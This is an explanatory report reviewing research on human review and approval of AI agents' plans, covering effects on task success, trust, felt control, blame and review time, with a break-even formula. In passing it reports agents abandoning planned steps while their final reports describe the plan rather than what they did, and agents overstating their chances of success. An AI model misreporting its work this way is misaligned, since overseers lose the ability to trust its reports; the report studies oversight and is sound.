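These features and a measure of readability together explained only 12% of the variation in preferences for maths and 14% for trivia, so why people preferred some plans remains mostly unknown. They explained even less of the variation in helpfulness, 5% for trivia and none for maths. Shorter plans did help people more with trivia, so brevity was not always a bad guide. There was no clear sign that overlap with the question helped.

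People may like overlap because it suggests that the plan's writer understood the question. The developers Felder and colleagues interviewed often checked for that understanding too.

### A basketball question

One of the 129 questions was about a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots. Participants had to work out how many three-point shots she makes per game on average.

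The more popular plan uses totals for all 15 games:

- Free throws bring in 4 × 15 = 60 points, and two-point shots bring in 5 × 2 × 15 = 150.
- That leaves 345 − 60 − 150 = 135 points, or 45 three-point shots.
- Over 15 games, the average is 45 ÷ 15 = 3.

The other plan uses a single game:

- She scores 345 ÷ 15 = 23 points per game.
- Without free throws and two-point shots, 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points remain.
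- That makes 9 ÷ 3 = 3 three-point shots.

Everyone who used the single-game plan gave the right answer on their first try, compared with 30% of those who used totals. Balepur and colleagues suspect that people chose the method they knew, since people are often told to add everything up before dividing.

The popular plan may also have been missing a step. As the researchers summarize it, the plan finds the points from three-point shots and divides by the number of games, without dividing by three to turn points into shots. If the plan itself left out that division, anyone who followed it literally would have answered nine. Every step sounds reasonable, so a reader would probably notice the omission only by doing the arithmetic, which is most of the work the plan was supposed to guide.

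### Flaws that appear only during execution

Working through the steps in advance would not always have shown which plan would work. One trivia question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. Most people preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search. When one participant tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page called "Super Smash". The less popular plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the right answer.

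A reader can check whether a plan's steps follow from one another and cover the request. But whether the plan works also depends on how websites, files and programs will respond, and sometimes nobody knows that yet. A reviewer could have found the network rule that ruined a plan in the Waypoint interviews, because it was in another team's documentation, but could not have looked up what the search engine would return for a query nobody had typed.

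People can also carry out a correct step badly. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts to use the least helpful plans, some by people and some by an agent, and this was the most common cause of failure. One participant had to double the number of letters in "Jessica" but counted six letters instead of seven.

Running a plan in stages, as some developers already do, can expose such problems early. Many participants in the *Cocoa* study had the agent carry out one step at a time and used the results to revise the remaining steps.

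### Experts with more time

Even experts with time to think can't necessarily tell which plan will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers to read descriptions of pairs of AI methods in their own field and predict which method in each pair had performed better in experiments. They averaged nine minutes per judgment. The majority vote of five experts was right for only 22 of 45 pairs (49%). With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%.

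However, the outcomes were partly predictable. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on past results and given access to earlier papers was right for 29 of the 45 pairs and for 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Leading models without that training did no better than chance. The descriptions and earlier papers therefore contained useful clues that the experts had missed or misjudged.

Experts also rate plans differently once they see the results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a research proposal written by either a language model or a human expert. Reviewers had scored the proposals in advance, and other reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who had written the proposals. On a ten-point scale, the average effectiveness score fell from 6.0 to 4.1 for the model's proposals but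 stayed at 4.8 for the human ones.

Some weaknesses showed up only in the results, as when a method turned out no better than a simple alternative. But reviewers of the finished projects also complained about heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with other methods. The reviewers who saw only the proposals could have raised some of these points, but they hardly ever did. So people can overlook a flaw in a plan even when they have the expertise to recognise it in the finished work.

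### When an agent carries out the plan

The main limit of the Planorama study is that people followed the plans themselves, whereas an agent carries out its own plan. An agent with a calculator might easily do a long sum that confuses a person, but get stuck on a web page that a person would find easy. People also have some idea of their own strengths, so they may find it even harder to judge what will work for an agent than for themselves. And someone approving an agent's plan usually has no other plan to compare it with.

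Balepur and colleagues also had a GPT-4o agent follow the same plans. The plan that helped the agent more also helped people more on 57.3% of maths questions and 62.7% of trivia questions. The agent's success therefore predicted what helped people better than their own preferences did. But the agent and the participants did better with different plans on about four questions in ten, so findings about plans for people may not apply to plans for agents.

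People preferred the plan that helped the agent on 55.3% of maths questions and 49.0% of trivia questions, or 52% overall, which is about chance. This is the study's closest test of whether people can pick a good plan for an agent, but they might have chosen differently if the researchers had told them that an agent would follow the plan. The reward models picked the plan that helped the agent on only 35% to 43% of questions, which is worse than chance.

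The researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4o got wrong without a plan, and a current model could probably answer most of them without one. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* used newer models, but a model, rather than people, judged the plans. The model scored plans for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3, and the scores explained at most about 3% of the variation in whether the agent succeeded. Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for a stronger relationship.

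Users can't rely on the agent to tell them whether its plan will work, either. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. The agents' estimates were closest to their real success rates when the researchers told them to look for bugs.

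## How approval affects trust and the sense of control

A user who can't tell whether a plan will work may still trust the agent more, or feel more in control, because the agent asks before acting. An approval prompt shows the user the plan, lets them change it, and requires their agreement. An agent could provide some of these features without the others, for example by showing its plan and acting without waiting for agreement, or by asking for a yes or no without allowing edits.

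Studies often vary several of these at once. Waypoint, for example, gave developers both more information about each plan and better ways to comment on it, so the experiment can't show which change made them more willing to let the agent proceed. Other experiments separate the three better, but few of them involve plans.

### Being able to change the output

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it. Participants read nine facts about each of 20 American high school students and predicted the student's percentile on a maths test (the percentage of students who scored lower). Before starting, they chose whether their bonus for accuracy would depend on their own predictions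 or a statistical model's. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

The groups differed in how much they could change the model's predictions if they chose it:

| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment (288 people) | Chose the model, second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | | 71% |
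| Up to 2 percentiles each | | 68% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | |

People were far more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, but the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Those with a limit of two percentiles moved the predictions by an average of 1.3. The groups that could make adjustments also earned more, because more of their members relied on the model.

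In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers assigned the method for the first ten students and let participants choose one for the next ten. Those who could adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied with the process and thought better of the model relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use its predictions unchanged, compared with 12% of those who could not adjust it in the first. Some control at the start may make people more willing to give it up later, much as experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without manual approval. But people who couldn't adjust the model had made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they had not learned how inaccurate theirs were.

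### Feeling in control without having much control

Adjusting predictions by up to two percentiles gives people very little control over a model that is off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Even if someone moved every prediction the full two percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall only to about 15.5. The bonus in the second experiment dropped by ten cents for every five percentiles of error, so they would earn 20 cents either way. The option to adjust still raised the share of people choosing the model from 47% to 68%.

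The feeling of control was useful here because the model predicted better than the participants did, but it would presumably also make people more willing to use a bad model. The effect extends to human predictions too. In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust another person's predictions by up to five percentiles raised the share willing to use them from 21% to 41%.

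An edit button might reassure an agent's user in the same way, even if their edits barely affect what the agent does. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that someone who keeps the final choice over whether to use an AI assistant's work does not necessarily control the action that follows.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same prediction task and found that greater control doesn't guarantee better results. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between a model's predictions and another person's, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the predictions unchanged, while others could change them as much as they liked.

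| | Could not adjust | Could adjust freely |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the other person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the submitted predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Participants who could make changes were more confident, although their predictions were slightly worse. They adjusted 63% of the predictions, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they adjusted the least accurate quarter of predictions slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts.

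The participants had little chance of finding the worst errors because they saw only the same student profiles as the model. Those errors probably concerned students who had done much better or worse than their profiles suggested. A developer who knows about the nightly purge job has information the agent overlooked, so their correction to the trash plan could be much more valuable.

Editing a plan is also harder than changing a number, and may be less reassuring. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who edited plans were less confident about them.

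### Having to approve

*Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel differently about an assistant that asks before it acts. The abstract reports a sample of 451 employed adults in Germany, but the analysis includes 462. Each participant played an employee who needed to travel from Hamburg to Munich and gave the details to a chatbot. One version filed the travel request as soon as it had enough information. The other first repeated the details and waited for the participant to confirm them.

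Participants then rated the chatbot on five qualities. None of the ratings differed significantly between the two versions:

| What participants rated | p-value after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 1.00 |
| Autonomy (freedom to decide how to do the task) | 1.00 |
| Transparency (how clear the chatbot's workings were) | 0.21 |
| Ease of use | 1.00 |
| Usefulness | 1.00 |

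The paper does not give the average ratings for each version, so the direction of any small differences is unknown. In a sample this large, a moderate effect on any one rating would probably have been statistically significant, but a small one could easily have been missed.

When the researchers analysed all five ratings together, they found a barely statistically significant difference between the versions (p = 0.047). Pillai's trace, which measures the size of the difference, was 0.024, meaning that the version people used accounted for about 2.4% of the variation in the weighted combination of ratings that best separated the two groups. Because the method picks the best combination, this figure would average about 1.1% even if confirmation had no effect.

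Hennekeuser and colleagues conclude that confirmation affects the user's experience as a whole, but the evidence fits at least as well with the simpler conclusion that it made little difference. Age had clearer effects. Younger people found the chatbot more transparent and more useful.

This result may not extend to plans that contain real decisions. The confirmation only repeated details the participant had just supplied, and the trip was imaginary. People may care much more about approval when they could lose money or when the agent has chosen an approach they might dislike. The researchers also ran the two versions in separate phases, so differences between the phases could have hidden or created an effect.

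Clicking "approve" may also do little for the sense of control because people feel responsible mainly for what they have specified. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied this with a game in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. When a player pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way and won or lost points. In some rounds the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

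People usually perceive the time between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is, so researchers use how much people underestimate this time as an indirect measure of their sense of control. Didion and colleagues analysed data from 47 players, who underestimated the time between pressing the key and hearing the voice. The players did not underestimate the time between the voice and the movement, whichever key they had pressed. But when asked who had caused the movement, they mostly took credit if they had chosen the direction and mostly did not if they had pressed the space bar.

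Approving an unread plan is somewhat like pressing the space bar to let the computer choose a direction, and asking for a particular change is more like choosing an arrow. The comparison is loose because a user can read a plan before approving it, but the players could not know the computer's choice in advance.

### Seeing the steps without approving them

People may trust an assistant more when they can follow what it is doing, even if they have no say in it. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 car company employees, who sat in a mock-up car and gave requests to a voice assistant. One request was to find a contact's address in an email, navigate there and add a charging stop if the battery would run low.

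Each participant tried two versions, neither of which asked for approval. One worked silently and gave a full answer at the end. The other announced its planned steps and interim results about every five seconds, for example that it had found the address or was checking the battery.

Participants trusted the version with updates slightly more, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.042). They also found it less frustrating and rated it 1.2 points higher for speed, although both versions took the same time. The updates covered results as well as plans, so a plan alone might have had a smaller effect.

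Unlike the findings on confirmation, this gain in trust came from giving people extra information without asking them to make a decision. People may care more about knowing what an assistant is doing than about giving permission, but the studies also differed in design. The participants in the car tried both versions, whereas those booking travel used only one, and small differences are easier to detect when the same person tries both.

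The in-car assistant also followed a script and never made a mistake, so the study can't show whether the updates would have helped people notice an error, or whether people would have trusted a faulty assistant just as much.

In interviews afterwards, most participants wanted the assistant to check with them when a mistake could have serious consequences, such as when handling emails. They were happy for it to choose a fast-food stop by itself. Many also wanted fewer updates once it had proved reliable. This suggests people want to approve some actions and not others, a difference that an average across routine tasks could hide.

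### Whether people feel responsible for what they approve

The closest evidence on responsibility comes from *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten videos of the drone running into trouble, such as bad weather, and had seven seconds each time to choose an action or reject all the options. An AI blocked actions it considered unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. Those with one option could only accept or reject it, like a user at a permission prompt.

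In the final video, every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other three groups. They also felt they had understood the situation less and done less to cause the outcome, and they decided faster. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

So a small amount of choice was enough to make people feel responsible, just as a two-percentile adjustment was enough to make them accept a model. The feeling again did not match their real control, since people with more options felt more responsible for the final crash even though nobody could have prevented it.

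People with one option rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. The AI's option was correct in every video but the last, and rejecting it could not have saved the drone, so the low rejection rate is not evidence of carelessness.

Users who review a plan can usually ask for changes, so they may feel more responsible than users who can only accept or reject a command. Faas and colleagues found that the form of approval matters, but they had no group in which the AI acted without asking, so their experiment doesn't show whether people feel more responsible for an action when they have approved it.

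### Who gets the blame

Other people may blame the user even if the user does not feel responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against some applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined being that human. They saw the AI as less free to make its own choices, which seems to explain part of the difference.

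*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a much smaller difference. Observers held people who followed selfish advice about two points more responsible if the advice came from an AI rather than a person, but did not punish them differently.

Blame also depends on who chose the harmful action. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged cases in which a person and an AI made money by hacking bank accounts. If one had told the other to hack the accounts, participants blamed the person more, whether the person had given the order or carried it out. If the instruction was only to make money, they put more blame on whichever one had decided to hack.

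A user who asks an agent to make money and then approves a plan that includes hacking falls between these cases. Approval might shift blame from the agent to the user, even if the user never read the hacking step. None of these studies tested this, because none compared users who approved a plan with users whose agent acted without asking.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that human oversight can turn a person into a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when a larger system fails. Its example is a nurse blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. A record of approval could likewise lead to an agent's user being blamed for a flawed plan, even if they could not have recognised the flaw. The paper does not measure how often institutions assign blame this way.

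### Whether people check the later work less

No experiment appears to have tested whether approving a plan makes people check the finished work less. The closest evidence is indirect. One developer in the Waypoint interviews barely reviewed the code after reading the plan, and in Yan's simulation, people who had set rules in advance later approved more unrequested actions. Neither finding separates the effect of approval from other influences, such as what people had read or which actions they saw.

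Approval could instead make people check the result more carefully. They may feel responsible for the plan and, if they have read it, they know better what to look for.

An experiment could give three groups the same finished work, with the same planted flaw. One group would see only the work, another would read the plan first, and the third would read the plan and have to approve it. If fewer people caught the flaw in the third group than in the second, having to approve the plan would be the likely cause.

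### Whether trust becomes better placed

The evidence suggests that approval is more likely to raise trust than lower it, mainly because people like being able to change the plan. Seeing the steps may raise trust slightly, but having to say yes has no clear effect by itself.

There is no good evidence that any of this brings people's trust closer to how reliable the agent is. Most of these experiments could not have shown such an effect because they kept the system's quality constant. For instance, the in-car assistant always succeeded, so participants saw no failures that should have lowered their trust. He and colleagues did vary the quality of the plans, but letting people edit them did not make their trust better calibrated.

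Higher trust can still help people who start out trusting a system too little, as many of the forecasters did. But participants in the experiment by He and colleagues already trusted most of the flawed plans, and more trust would make calibration worse for people like them.

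## Whether plan review improves results enough to repay its time

Reviewing a plan could improve the finished work even if it doesn't make people's trust more accurate. Measuring that benefit requires comparing the results of an agent that works without a plan, one that follows its own unreviewed plan, and one that follows a plan someone has reviewed. The difference between the first two shows the effect of planning, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of review. If an experiment leaves out the unreviewed plan, researchers may attribute to review an improvement that the agent would have achieved by planning alone.

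No single experiment appears to have compared agents working with no plan, an unreviewed plan and a reviewed plan. Felder and colleagues compared reviewed plans with no plan, and every run passed their tests, with or without a plan. In a study by He and colleagues, overall success did not differ significantly between fixed plans and editable ones. Other researchers have compared no plan with an unreviewed plan.

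A full test would also count the time people spend, including on repairs afterwards. Someone who spends eight minutes reviewing a plan could have used that time to check the finished work, so a fair experiment would include a fourth group that sees no plan but gets eight extra minutes to check the result.

### What a plan adds without a reviewer

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by a coding agent to fix real software bugs. The agent's standard instructions include a four-part plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. The researchers removed the plan, left out one part, added parts, changed the order, or repeated the plan during the work. They tested each version with four language models.

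With the plan, the four models fixed between 38% and 65% of the 500 bugs in the main test. All four fixed fewer without it. The drop was large for DeepSeek-R1 and small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly worked in a similar way without being told to.

Agents generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. This may be because they treat a missing step as an instruction to skip it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small more consistently wrote tests to reproduce the bug when they had no plan than when their plan left out that step.

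DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence because they reflect a technical breakdown more than the effects of bad planning. When the plan left out the reproduction step, there were 349 cases in which the model wrote commands in a form the software couldn't read, and many attempts ended early.

The full plan sometimes did harm too. Without the plan, each model fixed between 4 and 16 bugs that it had failed to fix in three attempts with the plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan led the agent to write a faulty test, and the agent then kept changing the code to pass it.

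These results suggest that a reviewer who notices a missing step could help a lot, and that one who deletes a useful step to shorten the plan could leave the agent worse off than with no plan. But no user reviewed the plan in this experiment, and it was a general routine for fixing any bug rather than a proposal for a particular task. The models are also well behind today's best, which may need less guidance.

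### How closely agents follow the plan

A reviewer's correction helps only if the agent carries it out. In Liu and colleagues' main test, successful attempts included an average of 72% of the plan's parts with GPT-5 mini and 99% with Devstral-small. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. A product could do this automatically, without taking up anyone's time.

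Agents also leave out steps in everyday work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined recordings of developers using coding agents on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions where the agent stated a plan, it abandoned an average of 28% of the steps. This figure is approximate because a language model extracted the steps from the agents' messages, and about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the text. The study also matched steps to actions by broad type, such as reading or editing, so an agent that edited the wrong file could still appear to have followed its plan.

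Developers were no more or less likely to later change an agent's code when the agent had strayed further from its plan. Agents often learn something during the work that makes a planned step unnecessary, so dropping a step doesn't always make the result worse.

If an agent skips a step that the user had asked for as a correction, the correction is lost, and the user may not notice. When agents departed from their plans, their final reports tended to be closer to the plan than to what they had done. A developer who wants to know whether the agent made a correction has to check the code or the record of the agent's actions, which makes review take longer.

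### Why removing a plan is a poor test of its influence

If an agent does equally well without a plan, it might seem that the plan had no influence and that reviewing it was pointless. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, show why this doesn't follow. They gave agents tasks in which two pieces of information were useful and the agent could look up either one first. One plan put item A first, and another put item B first. With a model called GPT-5.6 Luna and a set of customer-service tasks for a shop, the agent looked up A first in:

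- 91% of runs with the plan that put A first
- 85% of runs with no plan
- 0.3% of runs with the plan that put B first

Removing the plan that favoured A changed the agent's choice by only six percentage points, because the agent tended to choose A anyway. Replacing it with the plan that favoured B changed the choice by 91 points. The plan therefore had a strong influence, which the comparison with no plan did not show.

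Without a plan, the agent's choice also depended on trivial details. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the sequence in which a customer's orders or reservations were listed on the screen. This cut the share of runs without a plan in which the agent chose A by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and task. When the agent had a plan, it almost always followed it, whichever sequence was used.

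The Waypoint runs without a plan show that the agents could meet the tested requirements unaided, but they don't show whether a bad plan would have done harm. To measure the value of corrections, an experiment should compare an agent that follows a flawed plan with one that follows the corrected version.

A plan can control what an agent does first without affecting the final result. Li and colleagues also ran 40 tasks to completion with three models, in 1,080 runs. Compared with having no plan, the effect on success rates ranged from a 19-point fall to an 8-point rise. For the shop and airline tasks, no difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The 19-point fall came from a group of only 12 tasks.

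These plans differed only in which of two harmless lookups came first, so large effects on success would have been surprising. Correcting a plan that would erase customers' data matters much more. But users also reorder and reword steps, and they may see the agent follow these edits without getting a better result.

### When someone joins in the planning

People can contribute most when they have information that the agent lacks. *Magentic-UI* gives the example of a user who asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, which the agent couldn't have learned from the request.

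The system's developers tested the value of such help by using language models to simulate users. The agent worked on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, answered its requests for help while it worked, and gave a final answer if the agent failed to produce one.

| Who helped the agent | Questions answered correctly |
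|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% |
| A simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% |
| A simulated user with extra information about each question | 51.9% |

The simulated user's extra information included a human-written plan for solving the question. The simulated user ran on GPT-4o, the same model as the agent, so its advantage came from the extra information. The plans often contained the answer, and the simulated user revealed it in about 6% of tasks despite instructions to guide the agent indirectly.

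The 22-point gain therefore does not measure the effect of reviewing plans. The informed simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which alone could account for most of the gain. It also helped during the work in 10% of tasks. Isolating the value of planning would require a simulated user that comments on the plan and then stays silent.

The paper describes human help as a way to improve accuracy in a fraction of the time people would need to do the tasks themselves. That may be right, since the agent rarely asked for help. But the experiment used a simulated user, so it can't show how much time a real person would spend reading plans to get the same improvement.

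*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studied people and simulated users who worked with an agent throughout a task. The tasks were planning trips, analysing tables of data and writing a research paper's section on earlier work. Here too, the simulated users had information the agent lacked, such as a traveller's preferences.

Working together improved the finished results but left more tasks unfinished at the 30-step limit. The table shows the trip-planning results for two of the four models, using the version of the agent that explicitly decided when to act, send a message or wait. In the last column, every unfinished trip counts as zero.

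| Model and condition | Tasks finished | Average score of finished trips, out of 1 | Average score of all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 99% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simulated user | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o alone | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o with a simulated user | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

With GPT-4o, the unfinished trips cancelled out the gain in quality. Some agents ignored messages or repeated actions, so involving the user had drawbacks beyond the time it took. Both models are old, and current agents probably handle such conversations better.

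In 150 sessions, 99 real people worked with agents and finished every task. They preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result in 86% of trip-planning sessions, 74% of data-analysis sessions and 66% of writing sessions. However, they were judging work they had helped to produce, and the agent working alone had only their first request to go on. People and agents exchanged about 500 words per session, and a preference for the result doesn't show that it was worth the time.

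Much of this benefit might be available without a plan. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) has a design that could help test this. In one condition, the agent receives only a summary of a bug report but can question a simulated user who has the full report and knows which files need changing. In another, the agent has the full report and can't ask questions. Comparing the two conditions shows how much of the missing information a conversation can recover. If people mainly use plan review to add details they left out, a more detailed first request or a few questions from the agent might help as much in less time.

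### Faster output with automatic approval

The time lost when an agent stops for approval includes the time it spends waiting. Among Claude Code customers on Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic reports that developers who use auto mode, its automatic checker, submit about 25% more pull requests.

The figure compares developers who adopted auto mode with developers who didn't. The adopters may already have used agents more heavily, done more routine work or belonged to teams with better tests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted for these differences, or whether the same developers submitted fewer pull requests before they switched. A company could measure auto mode's effect by assigning it to developers at random.

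A tally of pull requests also counts a small correction the same as a major feature, and it includes work that colleagues later reject. Even a 25% increase in useful work would be weak evidence about plan review, because auto mode removes permission prompts, which can interrupt a developer dozens of times in a session. Most tasks would need only one plan, perhaps with a revision or two, and a developer can review it before letting the agent carry it out in auto mode.

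### When review saves time

Whether a review saves time depends on how often plans are flawed, how often the reviewer improves them, and how much time a flawed plan would waste. It pays on average if

p × s × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H

where

- p is the chance that the plan is flawed
- s is the chance that the reviewer catches the flaw
- r is the chance that the resulting fix works
- L is the time lost if the flawed plan goes ahead
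- c is the time the review takes
- f is the chance that the reviewer spoils a sound plan
- H is the time lost when that happens

This extends the earlier rule about skimming, in which r stood for the time spent reading. The left side is the average time that review saves, and the right side is the average time it takes, including time lost to false corrections.

Suppose that one plan in five is flawed and that a flawed plan wastes L minutes if it isn't fixed. The reviewer spends 8 minutes on each plan and catches half of the flaws, and four fixes in five work. The reviewer also spoils one sound plan in ten, which wastes 10 minutes each time. On average, review saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × L, or 0.08 × L, minutes per plan and uses 8 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10, or 8.8, minutes. Review therefore breaks even when L is 110. It loses about 4 minutes per plan when L is 60 and gains about 10 when L is 240.

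Some of these values are close to measured ones. Review in ordinary plan mode took 8.2 minutes in the Waypoint experiment, and agents fulfilled 42 (82%) of the 51 requests that Felder and colleagues checked. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people probably spoiled about one sound plan in ten. The chance that a current agent's plan is flawed and the time a flaw would waste are both guesses.

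That time may be short when the user can discard the work. Agents took an average of 15 minutes to carry out the ordinary plans in the Waypoint experiment. If a user would notice a flaw as soon as the agent finished and could start again, L might be little more than 15 minutes. With one flawed plan in five, even a perfect reviewer would then save only about three minutes per plan on average. L is much larger if other work depends on the mistake before anyone finds it.

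### Careful review or a quick look

The break-even point rises sharply when reviewers catch fewer flawed plans. At a catch rate of 14%, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, an eight-minute review would save time overall only if a flawed plan wasted more than about six and a half hours. The catch rate for plans is probably higher.

Someone who catches so few flaws may also be spending much less than eight minutes. Suppose that a one-minute look catches 14% of flaws and leaves the other values unchanged. The average gain or loss per plan would be:

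| Time lost to a flawed plan | Eight-minute review, catches 50% | One-minute look, catches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | −4.0 minutes | −0.5 minutes |
| 110 minutes | 0 | +0.7 minutes |
| 240 minutes | +10.4 minutes | +3.6 minutes |

The quick look starts to save more time than it takes when a flawed plan would waste about 80 minutes, and the careful review becomes the better choice at about 120 minutes. A developer who skims most plans may therefore be using their time well, even though they miss most flaws.

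More thorough review has to improve results considerably to repay its time. If a review takes 18 minutes, as it did on average with Waypoint, and the other values stay the same, the break-even point rises from 110 minutes to 235. Raising r to 0.94, the share of requests that agents fulfilled from the Waypoint plans, lowers the break-even point only to 200 minutes. Developers lose less time if they can do something useful while the agent rewrites the plan.

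Choosing which plans to review can matter more than reviewing each one well. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and a flawed plan would waste 20 minutes on nine of them and 1,000 minutes on the tenth. Giving all ten plans the eight-minute review would save about 6 minutes in total, while reviewing only the tenth would save about 71. Developers who say they plan large features carefully and skip the plan for small changes follow much the same logic, provided they can tell in advance where a flawed plan would waste the most time.

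The formula leaves out some benefits. A developer may learn about the code from the plan, which could make the finished work quicker to check. They may also realise that they want something they hadn't asked for, such as a 30-day limit on the trash. The formula can include the second benefit if a plan counts as flawed whenever it would produce something the user doesn't want. That raises p. It also raises s, because people usually recognise their own preferences more easily than technical mistakes.

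### When the harm cannot be undone

For reversible mistakes, L is mostly the time needed to find the problem and redo the work. If an agent permanently deletes customers' data or sends money to the wrong account, rework cannot restore what was lost, so L must also include the value of the loss, converted into the same units as review time.

Even a very small chance of such harm can justify a review. Suppose only one plan in a thousand has a dangerous flaw and the other illustrative values stay the same. An eight-minute review would still be worth the time if the harm were as bad as losing about 375 hours of work, and the loss of a company's customer database could easily be worse. An average may also understate the case for review, because a company that could survive many small losses might not survive one very large one.

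False corrections can also cause permanent harm, as when a reviewer tells the agent to erase the stored copies of deleted bookmarks. With one flawed plan in five, review prevents harm in 8% of cases (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) and causes it in another 8% (0.8 × 0.1). If the two harms are equally bad, review is never worth the time with these values, however much is at stake. A reviewer who is unsure about a dangerous step would do better to ask the agent, or someone who knows the system, before changing it.

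A review can be worth its time and still leave most of the danger in place. If reviewers catch 50% of flawed plans and their fixes work four times in five, 60% of flawed plans still do harm. If they catch only 14%, then 89% still do harm. Anthropic recommends that a person still review the agent's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense because even an unreliable check can be worth a few minutes when the possible loss is enormous. A tested backup makes lost data recoverable whether the agent or the reviewer made the mistake, though it can't recall a payment or an email.
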